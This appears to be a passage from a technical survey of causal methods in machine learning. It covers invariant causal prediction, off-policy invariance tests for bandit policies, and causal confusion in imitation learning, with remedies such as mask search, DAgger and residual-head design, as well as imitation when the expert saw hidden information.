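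The extra accuracy comes with the risk that cooling will behave differently in a new country. Suppose that in a third country cooling depends mostly on things other than temperature, so that its noise has a variance of 9. The error of the model with both variables rises to 2.5, while the error of the model with altitude alone stays at 1. Nothing in the training data could have revealed this, because cooling behaved the same way in both training countries. In simulations, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that their method usually excluded unstable variables that had shifted between training environments and usually kept those that had not. For users who want more caution, they suggest predicting with every subset that passes and reporting the full range of predictions.

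The test threshold controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. At a threshold of zero, every subset passes and the method amounts to pooling. As the threshold rises, fewer subsets pass, until none do.

One experiment compared invariant selection with pooling at predicting a yeast gene's activity from the activity of other genes, in a strain where one of the predictor genes had been deleted. The two training environments were 160 measurements of unmodified yeast and measurements of almost 1,500 strains that each lacked a single gene, excluding the test strain. In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene's activity, so the learned relation still held and pooling worked well. In 269 others it was not a cause, and pooling made severe errors more often than invariant selection did. Invariant selection gave reasonable predictions in both groups. On School, a standard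 dataset for transfer between related tasks, it performed about as well as pooling, perhaps because the tasks were too similar.

### When an earlier policy made the decisions

In a bandit, the reward also depends on the action, and the recorded actions come from an earlier policy. If that policy used an unstable variable, an invariant set can fail the test.

In the bandit example with the stable variable X₂, the unstable variable X₁ and the hidden variable U, suppose γ is 1 in one hospital and −1 in another. Suppose also that the old policy chose action 0 with probability 0.9 when X₁ was positive and 0.1 otherwise. In the first hospital, a positive X₁ suggests a high U, so the policy tended to choose the better action, and the average reward at any given X₂ is about 0.45. In the second hospital, it tended to choose the worse action, and the average is about −0.45. A test on these records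 would reject {X₂}, even though it is invariant.

The old policy created the problem by opening the path e → X₁ → A → R. Comparing only rounds with the same action doesn't solve it, because the choice of action 0 is evidence about X₁ and therefore about U.

Saengkyongam and colleagues solve this by resampling the records to look as if another policy had made the decisions. This test policy may use only variables in the subset under test. A policy that flips a fair coin uses no variables at all, so it is allowed for every subset. Each recorded round receives an importance weight:

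weight = P(recorded action under the test policy) / P(recorded action under the old policy)

With the coin flip, a round in which the old policy made its usual choice has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a round with the unusual choice has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The procedure then draws a sample of distinct rounds, favoring those with high weights. In this sample, the action no longer depends on X₁. The average reward at any given X₂ is zero in both hospitals, so {X₂} passes.

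The old policy must have given every action a nonzero probability, because weighting cannot make up for actions that never appear in the records. Its probabilities must also be known or estimated from the records. Resampling requires many records. The proof that the test keeps its error rate requires the sample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, so a hundred times as many records allow a sample less than ten times as large.

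The test resembles the one in invariant causal prediction. It regresses the reward on the subset of observed variables, then compares the residuals across environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues use the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all residuals together and checks whether some environments have higher ranks than others. This test detects differences in average level well but can miss differences in spread. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer a test of variances and a more general test that can detect any difference in distribution.

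### Choosing the test policy and the final policy

Under the paper's assumptions, if a set of variables is invariant under one policy that uses only those variables, it is invariant under every such policy, so one test policy is enough in principle. But some test policies make an unstable set easier to detect. For {X₁, X₂} in the two hospitals, the effects of the two actions cancel under the coin flip, and the residuals average zero in both hospitals. Under a policy that chooses action 0 whenever X₁ is positive, the residuals average about 0.56 in one hospital and −0.56 in the other, a difference the Kruskal-Wallis test can easily detect.

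Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore propose using half of the data to search for the test policy with the lowest expected p-value, and the other half for the actual test. Using the same data for both would reject invariant sets too often. An alternative that needs less computation is to test each action separately, as if a policy had always chosen it, and correct for the number of tests. This keeps the actions from canceling each other out, but it would still miss the instability of {X₁, X₂} here, because the residuals for each action have the same distribution in both hospitals.

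In the last stage, the algorithm builds a policy from each passing subset. It estimates the expected reward of every action given the subset's variables, using a regression on the original records. The regression weights each round by one divided by the old policy's probability of the recorded action. The new policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated reward, or nothing if no subset passed.

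### The cost of searching every subset

A full search tests 64 subsets for six variables, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues timed the full search on six environments with 4,000 examples each. It took 0.067 seconds with six variables and 1.57 seconds with ten. At the ten-variable speed per subset, thirty variables would take about 19 days.

Invariant causal prediction can stop early if the empty set passes or two passing subsets have no variable in common, because the answer must then be empty. Assuming that there are only a few causes also reduces the number of subsets to test, since thirty variables have just 4,526 subsets of three or fewer.

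Screening reduces the number of variables before the search. A common tool is the Lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero. Under the assumptions of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and with unlimited data, screening doesn't change the result as long as it keeps every relevant variable. With finite data, screening can remove a true cause. If this happens up to 5 percent of the time, the guarantee of invariant causal prediction falls from 95 to 90 percent.

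At each step, greedy search considers every subset of variables that differs from the current one by a single variable. If any of these subsets pass the invariance test, it moves to the best predictor among them. Otherwise, it moves to the subset that comes closest to passing. With thirty variables, the search took 1.21 seconds. It has no theoretical guarantee, but in simulations with 15 stable and 15 unstable variables it outperformed pooling and the other methods compared. Saengkyongam and colleagues recommend both shortcuts for bandits.

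*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) avoids the exponential search by restricting the form of the model. The method predicts a yes-or-no outcome using yes-or-no rules joined by "and", such as "the patient has a certain mutation and is over sixty". If one rule fails, the prediction is "no" regardless of the other rules.

The algorithm adds one rule at a time. It considers a rule only if the outcome is independent of the environment among the cases the rule would settle. It stops when the same independence holds among the cases that satisfy every rule so far. Each step needs about one test per candidate rule, so the total number of tests grows in proportion to the number of candidates times the length of the list.

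Godon and colleagues prove that a list that meets both conditions uses all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects. Some irrelevant variables may remain, but a further pruning step can remove them. The proof assumes that the test results are correct, that the true mechanism has the same "and" form apart from noise, and that the environment acts on the observed variables but not directly on the outcome. Swapping "yes" and "no" extends the method to rules joined by "or". The method would not suit the worked bandit example, where the reward is a sum of continuous quantities and the hidden variable is essential.

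### Simulated decisions and warfarin doses

Saengkyongam and colleagues first tried the off-policy test on a simulated bandit with one stable and one unstable variable, both used by the old policy. They ran it 500 times at each of five sample sizes between 1,000 and 81,000 rounds. The invariant set {X₂} passed at a high rate at every sample size. The other three subsets passed less often as the number of rounds grew. Spreading the same number of rounds over more environments made the test better at rejecting them.

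Their study of real patients concerned warfarin, whose correct dose varies widely from person to person. The records cover about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and include each patient's correct dose. The researchers could therefore simulate choosing a low, medium or high dose and score each choice by its distance from the correct one. The data did not identify the continents, so the researchers divided the research groups into four environments by the racial composition of their patients. The simulated old policy chose doses from body mass index alone.

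To limit the search, they kept the ten features that best predicted the dose, two of which were genetic. They also replaced the strict pass-or-fail rule with a ranking. From the 20 subsets with the highest p-values, they took the three with the highest estimated reward. One baseline used the three best subsets by estimated reward alone, and another used all ten features. They trained each method on three environments and tested it on the fourth.

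On the original data, all the methods earned about the same reward. The researchers suggest that the environments may not have differed enough.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid the two genetic features and replaced them with an artificial predictor, which the old policy used. The predictor combined the hidden features with a strength that varied by environment. The invariant method beat both baselines in most held-out environments and nearly matched a version set in advance to exclude the artificial predictor. Among subsets with similar training rewards, those with higher p-values also tended to yield higher rewards in the held-out environment, which supports ranking subsets by p-value. Because the researchers built the instability into the data, the experiment cannot show how often real medical records contain such a variable.

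The method failed when the third environment was held out, because it did not exclude the artificial predictor. The researchers think the instability may have been too weak to detect in the remaining three environments.

### Similar environments, weak tests and correlated variables

A test can detect an unstable variable only if that variable behaves differently across the training environments. In a simulation with six variables, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues needed more than four training environments to recover an invariant set, and more than five to match a model that was given the true causes. How the environments differ also matters. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal noise, intervening separately on each variable other than the target is enough to identify all the direct causes, provided each intervention sets its variable to a value other than its usual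 average.

Without that proviso, effects can cancel. In one of their examples, the target has two direct causes, V and W:

- V := noise
- W := −V + noise
- target := V + W + noise

When nobody intervenes, V drops out of the sum, so the target varies only with its own noise and the noise in W. Setting V to zero leaves the target's distribution unchanged. Setting W to zero does too, if the noise terms in V and W have the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test across all three environments, and the method finds neither cause.

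A subset can also pass because there is too little data to reject it. In the weather example, the residual variances for cooling alone were 0.70 and 0.85. With 100 records per country, a standard test of variances at the 5 percent level would miss this difference more than four times out of five. In invariant causal prediction, an extra passing subset can only shorten the list of causes. Here it would leave the list empty, since altitude and cooling would each pass alone. When the aim is to choose a policy, the same kind of mistake can lead to a policy that uses an unstable variable, as may have happened with the third warfarin environment. A stricter standard for passing reduces this risk but also rejects more subsets that are invariant.

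Strong correlations between variables can also prevent the search from finding causes. If two variables are near copies of each other and one is a cause, a subset with either of them may pass. No variable then appears in every passing subset, so the search returns an empty set. Saengkyongam and colleagues got this result on the original warfarin data, and they mention high correlation as a possible reason.

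The passing subsets still indicated that at least one of race and VKORC1, a gene for part of an enzyme complex that acts on vitamin K, influences the reward, directly or through other variables. The analysis could not determine which. A policy can use either of two such variables with similar results, as long as the two stay correlated in new environments.

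## Finding what drives an expert's actions by intervention

Tests for invariant sets compare data from several environments. In imitation learning, the demonstrations often come from one expert in one environment, so there is nothing to compare. De Haan and colleagues, who named causal confusion in 2019, get the missing information by intervening. They train a policy that can act on any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets and observe the results.

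### Adding the expert's previous action

To study causal confusion under controlled conditions, de Haan and colleagues induced it in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, the one-legged hopping robot Hopper, and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. For each task, the researchers cloned two policies with identical networks and demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number, or the unmodified screen.

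With the ordinary inputs, the clones approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. When the previous action was added to the inputs, they needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because both versions made almost no errors there. In Pong, the version with the previous action had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward when it played.

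The researchers planted the nuisance input in these tasks, but they also point to a case where nobody did. Wang, Devin and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. All the policies received an overhead view of the scene, and some also received the car's recent positions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these results:

| Policy | Held-out perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
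|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's held-out actions, so lower is better. The policy with history predicted these actions better but drove much worse. Collision counts varied widely, but the policy with history did worse on both distance and interventions. History also contains information that helps a driver, so its harm here must have outweighed that benefit.

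### Why the recordings cannot identify the causes

Standard causal discovery algorithms look for variables that become independent once others are known. In the causal graph that de Haan and colleagues use, the previous state and action influence everything in the current state. A current variable should then count as a cause of the expert's action if it still helps predict that action once the previous state and action are known.

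In MountainCar, the true causes of the expert's action are the car's position and speed. On its own, position carried 0.377 bits of information about that action, speed carried 0.707 and the previous action carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so by this test none of the three is a cause, which is wrong for position and speed.

The test fails because fixed equations determine the car's current position and speed from its previous position, speed and action. Once the previous values are known, the current ones add no information. Discovery algorithms assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Deterministic physics violates this assumption, as does any input that never changes during an episode, such as the goal of the task.

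An intervention, such as switching on the brake light by hand, avoids the problem. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have identified the causes of the expert's actions.

### One network for every mask

The method represents each possible set of causes as a mask G, a list with a zero or a one for each of the n input variables, and trains a single network for all 2ⁿ masks:

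action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The operator ⊙ multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask, so a zero hides the variable. The network also receives the mask, which lets it distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. Each training step draws a new mask at random and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the variables left visible. After training, each mask defines a policy, so there is no need to train 2ⁿ separate networks.

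Held-out error cannot choose among these policies, since it may favor the ones that use the nuisance input. One way to choose is to run them and measure their reward:

1. Draw a mask, favoring those that the current weights rate highly.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression of reward on the masks tried so far, with one weight per variable.
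4. Repeat with the new weights.
5. At the end, keep the variables with positive weights.

The regression makes the search feasible because, with 30 variables, it has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant. De Haan and colleagues call it a linear energy model, in which the probability of drawing a mask is proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ).

Suppose, for example, that a driving policy earns a reward of 100 with the pedestrian as its only input, 20 with the pedestrian and the brake light, and 0 with the light alone or with no input. With one trial per mask, a variable's weight is the average reward with it minus the average reward without it. The pedestrian gets a weight of 60 − 0 = 60 and the light gets 10 − 50 = −40, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. The model's prediction for each of the four masks is off by 20, but it still ranks the best mask first, which it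 may not do if the variables interact more strongly.

The other way to choose is to query the expert. The learner runs a mixture of the masked policies and collects the states in which they disagree most. The expert says what to do in those states, and the masks whose policies best match its answers score highest. A frame with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off would be a good one to ask about, because the two explanations predict different actions there.

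Images need an extra step because no single pixel corresponds to a cause. For the Atari games, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers and reconstructs the frame from them. Its training objective encourages each number to capture a separate factor of variation.

### What the search achieved

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes closed most of the performance gap to a clone trained without the nuisance input. The search also found the correct causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until its behavior is hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to perform as well.

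In Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a clone trained on compressed frames without the digit, and it improved results in Enduro. Compression itself reduced performance somewhat. To see what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers replaced the masked-out numbers with random values and reconstructed the frames. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable.

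Expert queries worked less well, closing only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, and were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between agreeing with the expert and earning reward. The experiment with rotated MountainCar inputs showed that both kinds of search also need inputs that represent separate factors.

The trial runs use rewards, which ordinary imitation learning does not have. They can reveal an input that misleads the policy once it takes over from the expert. However, because they measure success in a single environment, an input that is reliable there but would fail in another town or room could still receive a positive weight.

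### Copycats and inertia

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have described one failure under three names: causal confusion, the inertia problem and the copycat problem. In this failure, the policy predicts the expert's next action from earlier actions.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the inertia problem in driving policies trained on recordings from a simulator. A car waiting at a red light almost always stays still in the next frame, so the policies associated low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. A policy that receives a single image needs the speed to judge when to accelerate or brake, so removing the speedometer reading doesn't solve the problem. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the image-processing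 part of the network to predict the speed as well, which encourages it to pick up visual cues such as free road and traffic lights.

They also found that more demonstrations can make a policy worse in new surroundings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and the share of rare, informative situations need not grow with the dataset.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in every frame except the one where the light changes, but on the road it would never start. They propose that the problem arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. The policy can infer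 the past action from two successive frames, even if that action is not an explicit input.

To test this, they cloned policies for six simulated robots from pairs of successive observations. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next action from its previous nine. The clones were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. On Hopper, for example, the squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never moved.

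Discarding the history would not have helped, because the robots' observations contained joint positions but no velocities. In five of the six tasks, the clone given two frames did better than the clone given one.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the harmful part of the history. Their policy has an encoder that turns the observations into features and a decoder that turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features and the current action, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction difficult. The current action already gives the adversary the information that the two actions share, so removing that information from the features, where the decoder needs it, would not make the prediction harder.

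On Hopper, a policy trained with this adversary had more than ten times the held-out error of the ordinary clone, 0.0095 against 0.0009, but it earned a reward of 683 instead of 293. Adding a penalty on the amount of information in the features raised the reward to 1,086. The method needs no expert queries or trial runs, but engineers must know in advance that the previous action is the problem. It brought no significant improvement on tasks with images.

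### Confounding or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis because nothing is hidden in these experiments. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the right action for each input stays the same. Here the learner's own mistakes cause the shift.

Both descriptions fit the driving example, depending on the inputs. If the brake light is the only input, seeing it on and switching it on give different probabilities of braking, because the pedestrian influences both the light and the driver. If the inputs also include the pedestrian, the two probabilities are equal, so no confounding remains.

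Spencer and colleagues repeated several cloning experiments with stronger optimization and different networks. On MountainCar, giving the clone the previous action did no harm. It scored −105.4 with that input and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert (scores closer to zero are better). On the walking robot Walker2d, the extra input lowered the reward from 5,349 to 4,451, though the results varied a lot between runs. Better training can therefore remove some of the failures that de Haan and colleagues reported, but these results do not show that it removes all of them.

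De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL's training curves on Hopper did not differ significantly with and without the previous action as an input. GAIL trains on situations the learner itself gets into, so relying on a cue that fails there lowers its reward during training. This result fits the covariate-shift account, although a causal account would also predict that learning from one's own actions helps.

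The diagnoses suggest different remedies. If the problem is a misleading input, engineers should find it and remove it. If it is covariate shift, they should keep all the inputs and train the policy on the situations it will meet. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's policy, so more data and a flexible network are enough.
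- **Intermediate:** the network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, but the expert occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Old demonstrations and a simulator are enough.
- **Hard:** the network cannot represent the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states the expert never visited. Only further help from the expert can prevent errors from compounding.

For the intermediate case, they propose reweighting the demonstrations. The learner runs in a simulator, and each recorded state receives the weight

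weight = P(state under the learner) / P(state under the expert)

In the driving example, one of every hundred recorded frames shows a pedestrian in the road while the light is off. Under the policy "brake if the light is on", this rises to ten of every hundred frames, because the car never brakes. These frames therefore each receive a weight of 10. Frames with the light on receive a weight of 0, since they never occur under this policy. The policy's error rises from 2 percent on the original recordings to 10 percent on the weighted ones, while "brake if there is a pedestrian" still makes no errors. Retraining would now favor the pedestrian rule without anyone identifying the light as a nuisance. A new policy produces new states, so the procedure alternates between simulation and training.

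If no weight exceeds C, perfectly estimated weights reduce the bound on the number of mistakes from TCε to Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. For 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and C = 10, the bound falls from 1 mistake to 0.1. Spencer and colleagues did not demonstrate a practical gain, because the standard benchmarks were too easy to show one.

The distinction matters most when a variable really is hidden. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning can then fail even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which no reweighting can repair the policy. The example involves a single decision, so errors cannot compound.

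### Asking the expert again

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the best-known remedy for covariate shift in imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
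3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

In the driving example, suppose the first policy relies on the brake light. When it drives for 100 frames in a simulator, ten of them show a pedestrian in the road with the light off, and the expert labels all ten "brake". The policy "brake if the light is on" was wrong on 2 of the original 100 frames, and it is wrong on 12 of the combined 200. Further rounds add more such frames as long as the learner keeps ignoring pedestrians.

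Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the learner's performance falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over afterwards. For plain cloning, the bound is T²ε. The improvement disappears if a single error can ruin the rest of an episode, because u can then be as large as T.

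The main drawback of DAgger is how much of the expert's time it takes. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a clone trained without the nuisance input. With the same small number of queries, their own search did better than DAgger because it only had to decide which inputs to keep. A human may also find it hard to give precise steering commands for a car that someone else is controlling, and collecting labels in dangerous situations puts the driver at risk.

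Wen and colleagues got different results when they tested all these methods on robots whose previous action was not a separate input. They let the mask search interact with the environment 100 times. The table shows the average reward in two of the tasks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 275 | 363 |
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 |
| Mask search of de Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 |
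| Information penalty without the adversary | 473 | 962 |
| Adversary and information penalty | 1,086 | 1,296 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 |

The mask search did worse than plain cloning from two frames in both tasks. Wen and colleagues believe it failed because it could not separate the factors in these observations. With 1,000 queries, DAgger was the best method in both tasks and came close to the expert on Walker2d. Spencer and colleagues note that the version without the adversary still improves on plain cloning, although it does nothing specific about the previous action. They see this as further evidence that a better choice of network solves part of the problem.

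### Masks inside a transformer policy

Modern robot policies process images with large networks whose internal features do not correspond to separate factors. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask search to such a policy anyway. Its method, Causal-ACT, builds on the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of actions at once. During training, a random mask hides some of the image features. Afterwards, the same linear model uses the reward from trial runs to search for a good mask.

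The researchers compared ACT and Causal-ACT on a simulated robot that has to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The training scene also contained six irrelevant cubes in fixed positions, which they removed for the test. ACT's success rate dropped from 89 to 23 percent, and Causal-ACT's from 96 to 82 percent. The two policies still touched the red cube about equally often in the changed scene, but ACT often failed to lift it or hand it over.

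Random masks account for part of the gain. In the changed scene, the success rate was 48 percent with a randomly chosen mask instead of the one found by the search, and 2 percent with a mask that kept every feature. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network was trained too little on complete inputs. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since the images produce 153,600 features and a random mask keeps each with probability one half, so training essentially never includes a mask that keeps them all. In MountainCar, which has three inputs, one random mask in eight keeps them all.

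Chen and colleagues argue that the method does not require disentangled inputs. They prove that the function from the true causes to the expert's action is well defined even when the inputs influence one another, including in circular ways. This does not fully answer de Haan and colleagues' concern that a single input can contain both a cause and a nuisance, which no mask can separate. The experiment may have avoided this problem because its features form a 15 by 20 grid of image positions and the irrelevant cubes never moved, so a mask could hide the cubes' positions.

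The search also cannot establish which features are causes. Determining 153,600 weights by regression would take at least that many episodes. A shorter search can find a mask that works well, but many other masks might work equally well.

Varying the scene during training was a strong alternative. Ordinary ACT succeeded in 91 percent of tests, more than Causal-ACT, when the demonstrations contained one to six irrelevant cubes, each number equally often, in varying colors and positions. It succeeded in only 34 percent when the training scenes nearly always had six cubes. The mask search required a reward but not the additional demonstrations. All these results come from a single simulated task.

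### When copying is the exact solution

Guo and colleagues report that by November 2026, each form of causal confusion still had its own fix, and none had been shown to work for another form. DAgger was the general but resource-intensive alternative. They studied a new form of causal confusion that arises when engineers correct a large robot policy without retraining it.

In their setup, the large policy proposes an action, and a small network called the residual head adds a correction. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The residual head learns from these takeovers, and its target is the difference between the two actions:

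target correction = operator's action − proposed action

It seems natural to give the residual head the proposed action as an input, since that is what it has to correct. But its prediction error is then

correction − (operator's action − proposed action) = (proposed action + correction) − operator's action

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary clone that predicts the operator's action from the same inputs. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems have the same solutions. The head can copy the proposed action with its sign reversed, which cancels the large policy's contribution, but it must then produce the operator's entire action by itself. A small network trained on a few takeovers is unlikely to manage this, since the large policy has already failed at it.

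To fix this, they withhold the proposed action and give the head only the size of the proposed movement, along with the camera images and the robot's joint positions. They tested this on a simulated robot that places a soft thermal pad on a target. The large policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into robot actions and is built on a pretrained vision-language model.

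| Version | Success rate | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Large policy alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a residual head that receives the proposed action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| With a residual head that does not receive it | 95.0% | 80.4% |

With the proposed action as an input, the robot often hovered above the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out. Averaged over ten trials, overlap still improved, so the head had learned something useful, but the robot completed the task less often than with no correction.

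On a real robot that inserts plugs into sockets, two hours of takeovers raised the success rate of π0.5 from 10 to 53.3 percent. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the human decides when to intervene, reached 20 percent with the same amount of human work.

Guo and colleagues contrast this case with the copycat and inertia problems, in which a previous action happens to predict the next one. Here the proposed action is part of the target by definition, so copying it is an exact solution that no amount of data will rule out. Unlike the brake light, the copied term stays valid in every environment, so a test for invariance would not reject it.

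Under the theorem, a clone of the operator could still do the task well, given enough takeovers and a large enough head. The harm comes from giving a hard learning problem to a small network with little data, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' explanation of the earlier cases. Still, removing one input, the remedy de Haan and colleagues would suggest, more than doubled the success rate.

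## Choosing observations when the expert saw something the learner cannot

In the causal confusion experiments, the learner had access to everything the expert acted on, so the right inputs were the causes of the expert's action. This rule fails when the expert has information the learner lacks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who looks straight ahead but hears cars honking behind and to the side. The recordings contain video but no sound.

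In the toy version, the front, rear and side views are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is 1 if an odd number of views are 1. The driver copies the horn and always earns a reward of 1. A learner with all three cameras can compute the horn's value and earn the same reward, but it needs the rear and side views, which the driver never looked at. Without the side camera, every policy earns 0.5 on average.

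Hidden information can also make an available observation harmful. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, a robot chooses between two routes to a goal. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered route succeeds 75 percent of the time in any weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert cannot sense the wind and takes the route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The learner knows where the goal is but not which way it is facing. It has a compass, but wind reverses the reading.

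In the demonstrations, the compass helps predict the expert's choice. The expert takes the exposed route 60 percent of the time when the compass indicates it, and the sheltered route 86 percent of the time when the compass indicates that one. But if a learner follows the compass, its route depends on the wind, which the expert's never did. In windy conditions, the learner takes the exposed route two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for the expert.

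| Policy | Success with wind in 25% of runs (as in training) | Success with wind in 75% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without the compass | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone with the compass | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Always follow the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |

For each input they receive, the two clones choose each route as often as the expert did. A learner that ignores the compass and always takes the sheltered route, which the expert took more often, succeeds 75 percent of the time in both conditions.

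An observation can mislead in this way even if it is a cause of the reward. Suppose the robot also earned a fixed bonus whenever the compass gave a certain reading, whichever route the robot took. The compass would then affect the reward, but following it would do just as much harm.

### A graphical condition for imitation

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a clone can match the expert's reward distribution without anyone recording the reward. They assume that engineers know the causal graph, including where hidden variables act. Their π-backdoor criterion works as follows:

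1. Delete the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining path between the action and the reward comes from shared influences, not from the action's effects.
2. Choose a set of recorded variables that the action does not influence.
3. Check whether knowing these variables closes every remaining path between the action and the reward.

If a set passes, the learner should choose each action with the same probability as the expert did, given the variables in the set. The expert's choice then contains no further information about the hidden influences on the reward, so replacing the expert with the learner leaves the reward distribution unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in every model with the given graph. They also prove that if no set passes, the graph and the recordings cannot guarantee successful imitation in every such model.

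The compass lies on the path action ← orientation → compass ← wind → reward. Two arrows meet at the compass, so the path is closed unless the learner uses the compass reading. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar graph by modifying their highway example, where the drones miss the front car's tail light. In the modified version, the light influences the driver and a car in the left lane, while the weather influences both the left car's braking and the reward. A clone that used only the front car's speed matched the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, with an L1 distance of 0.0018 (zero means identical). Adding the left car's braking as an input raised the distance to 0.2937.

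No set of observations works in the original highway example, because the path action ← tail light → reward contains no recorded variable that could block it. If the light influenced only the driver, the recorded positions and speeds would be enough.

The compass with a bonus also fails the criterion, because a path stays open whether or not the learner uses the reading. But in that example, a learner that ignores the reading matches the expert's average reward. Failing the criterion means there is no guarantee that covers every model with the graph, though a clone may still do well in a particular model.

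The recorded probabilities can sometimes help where the graph alone does not. If the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable S, the learner can aim to reproduce the expert's distribution of S. For example, if S equals 1 in 30 percent of cases after one action, 80 percent after the other and 60 percent under the expert, the learner should take the second action 60 percent of the time. This requires knowing the effect of each action on S, which engineers can sometimes calculate from other recorded variables despite hidden confounding. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this approach reached an L1 distance of 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for ordinary cloning.

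### Several decisions in a row

Checking each action separately is not enough when the learner's early actions change what it sees later, as a simple case of one of Kumor and colleagues' graphs shows. An initially hidden coin toss determines the expert's first action, which leaves a visible trace. The result of the toss becomes visible before the second action, in which the expert copies the trace. The reward is 1 if the second action matches the toss.

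In the recordings, the trace and the toss always agree, so either one predicts the second action perfectly. But the learner has to guess the first action, so its own trace matches the toss only half the time. It earns 0.5 on average if it bases its second action on the trace, but always earns 1 if it uses the toss, even when its first action was wrong.

Kumor and colleagues therefore start with the last action and work backward. After choosing an action's inputs, they replace the expert's rule for that action in the graph with the learner's, then check the action before it. An earlier action passes if its inputs close the remaining paths to the reward, or if it no longer influences the reward. This condition is again sufficient and necessary, and their algorithm finds suitable inputs in polynomial time if any exist.

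They also sampled 10,000 random models for each of several small graphs. In one graph, where the second action can correct the first, the learner's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04 percent with the inputs chosen by the sequential method, 0.26 percent with all available observations, and 0.27 percent with only those the expert had used. The bias from using the wrong inputs was usually small, but it clearly hurt the learner's performance in a second simulation, which combined highway data with a causal model that the researchers had designed to be adversarial.

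### From two decisions to two thousand

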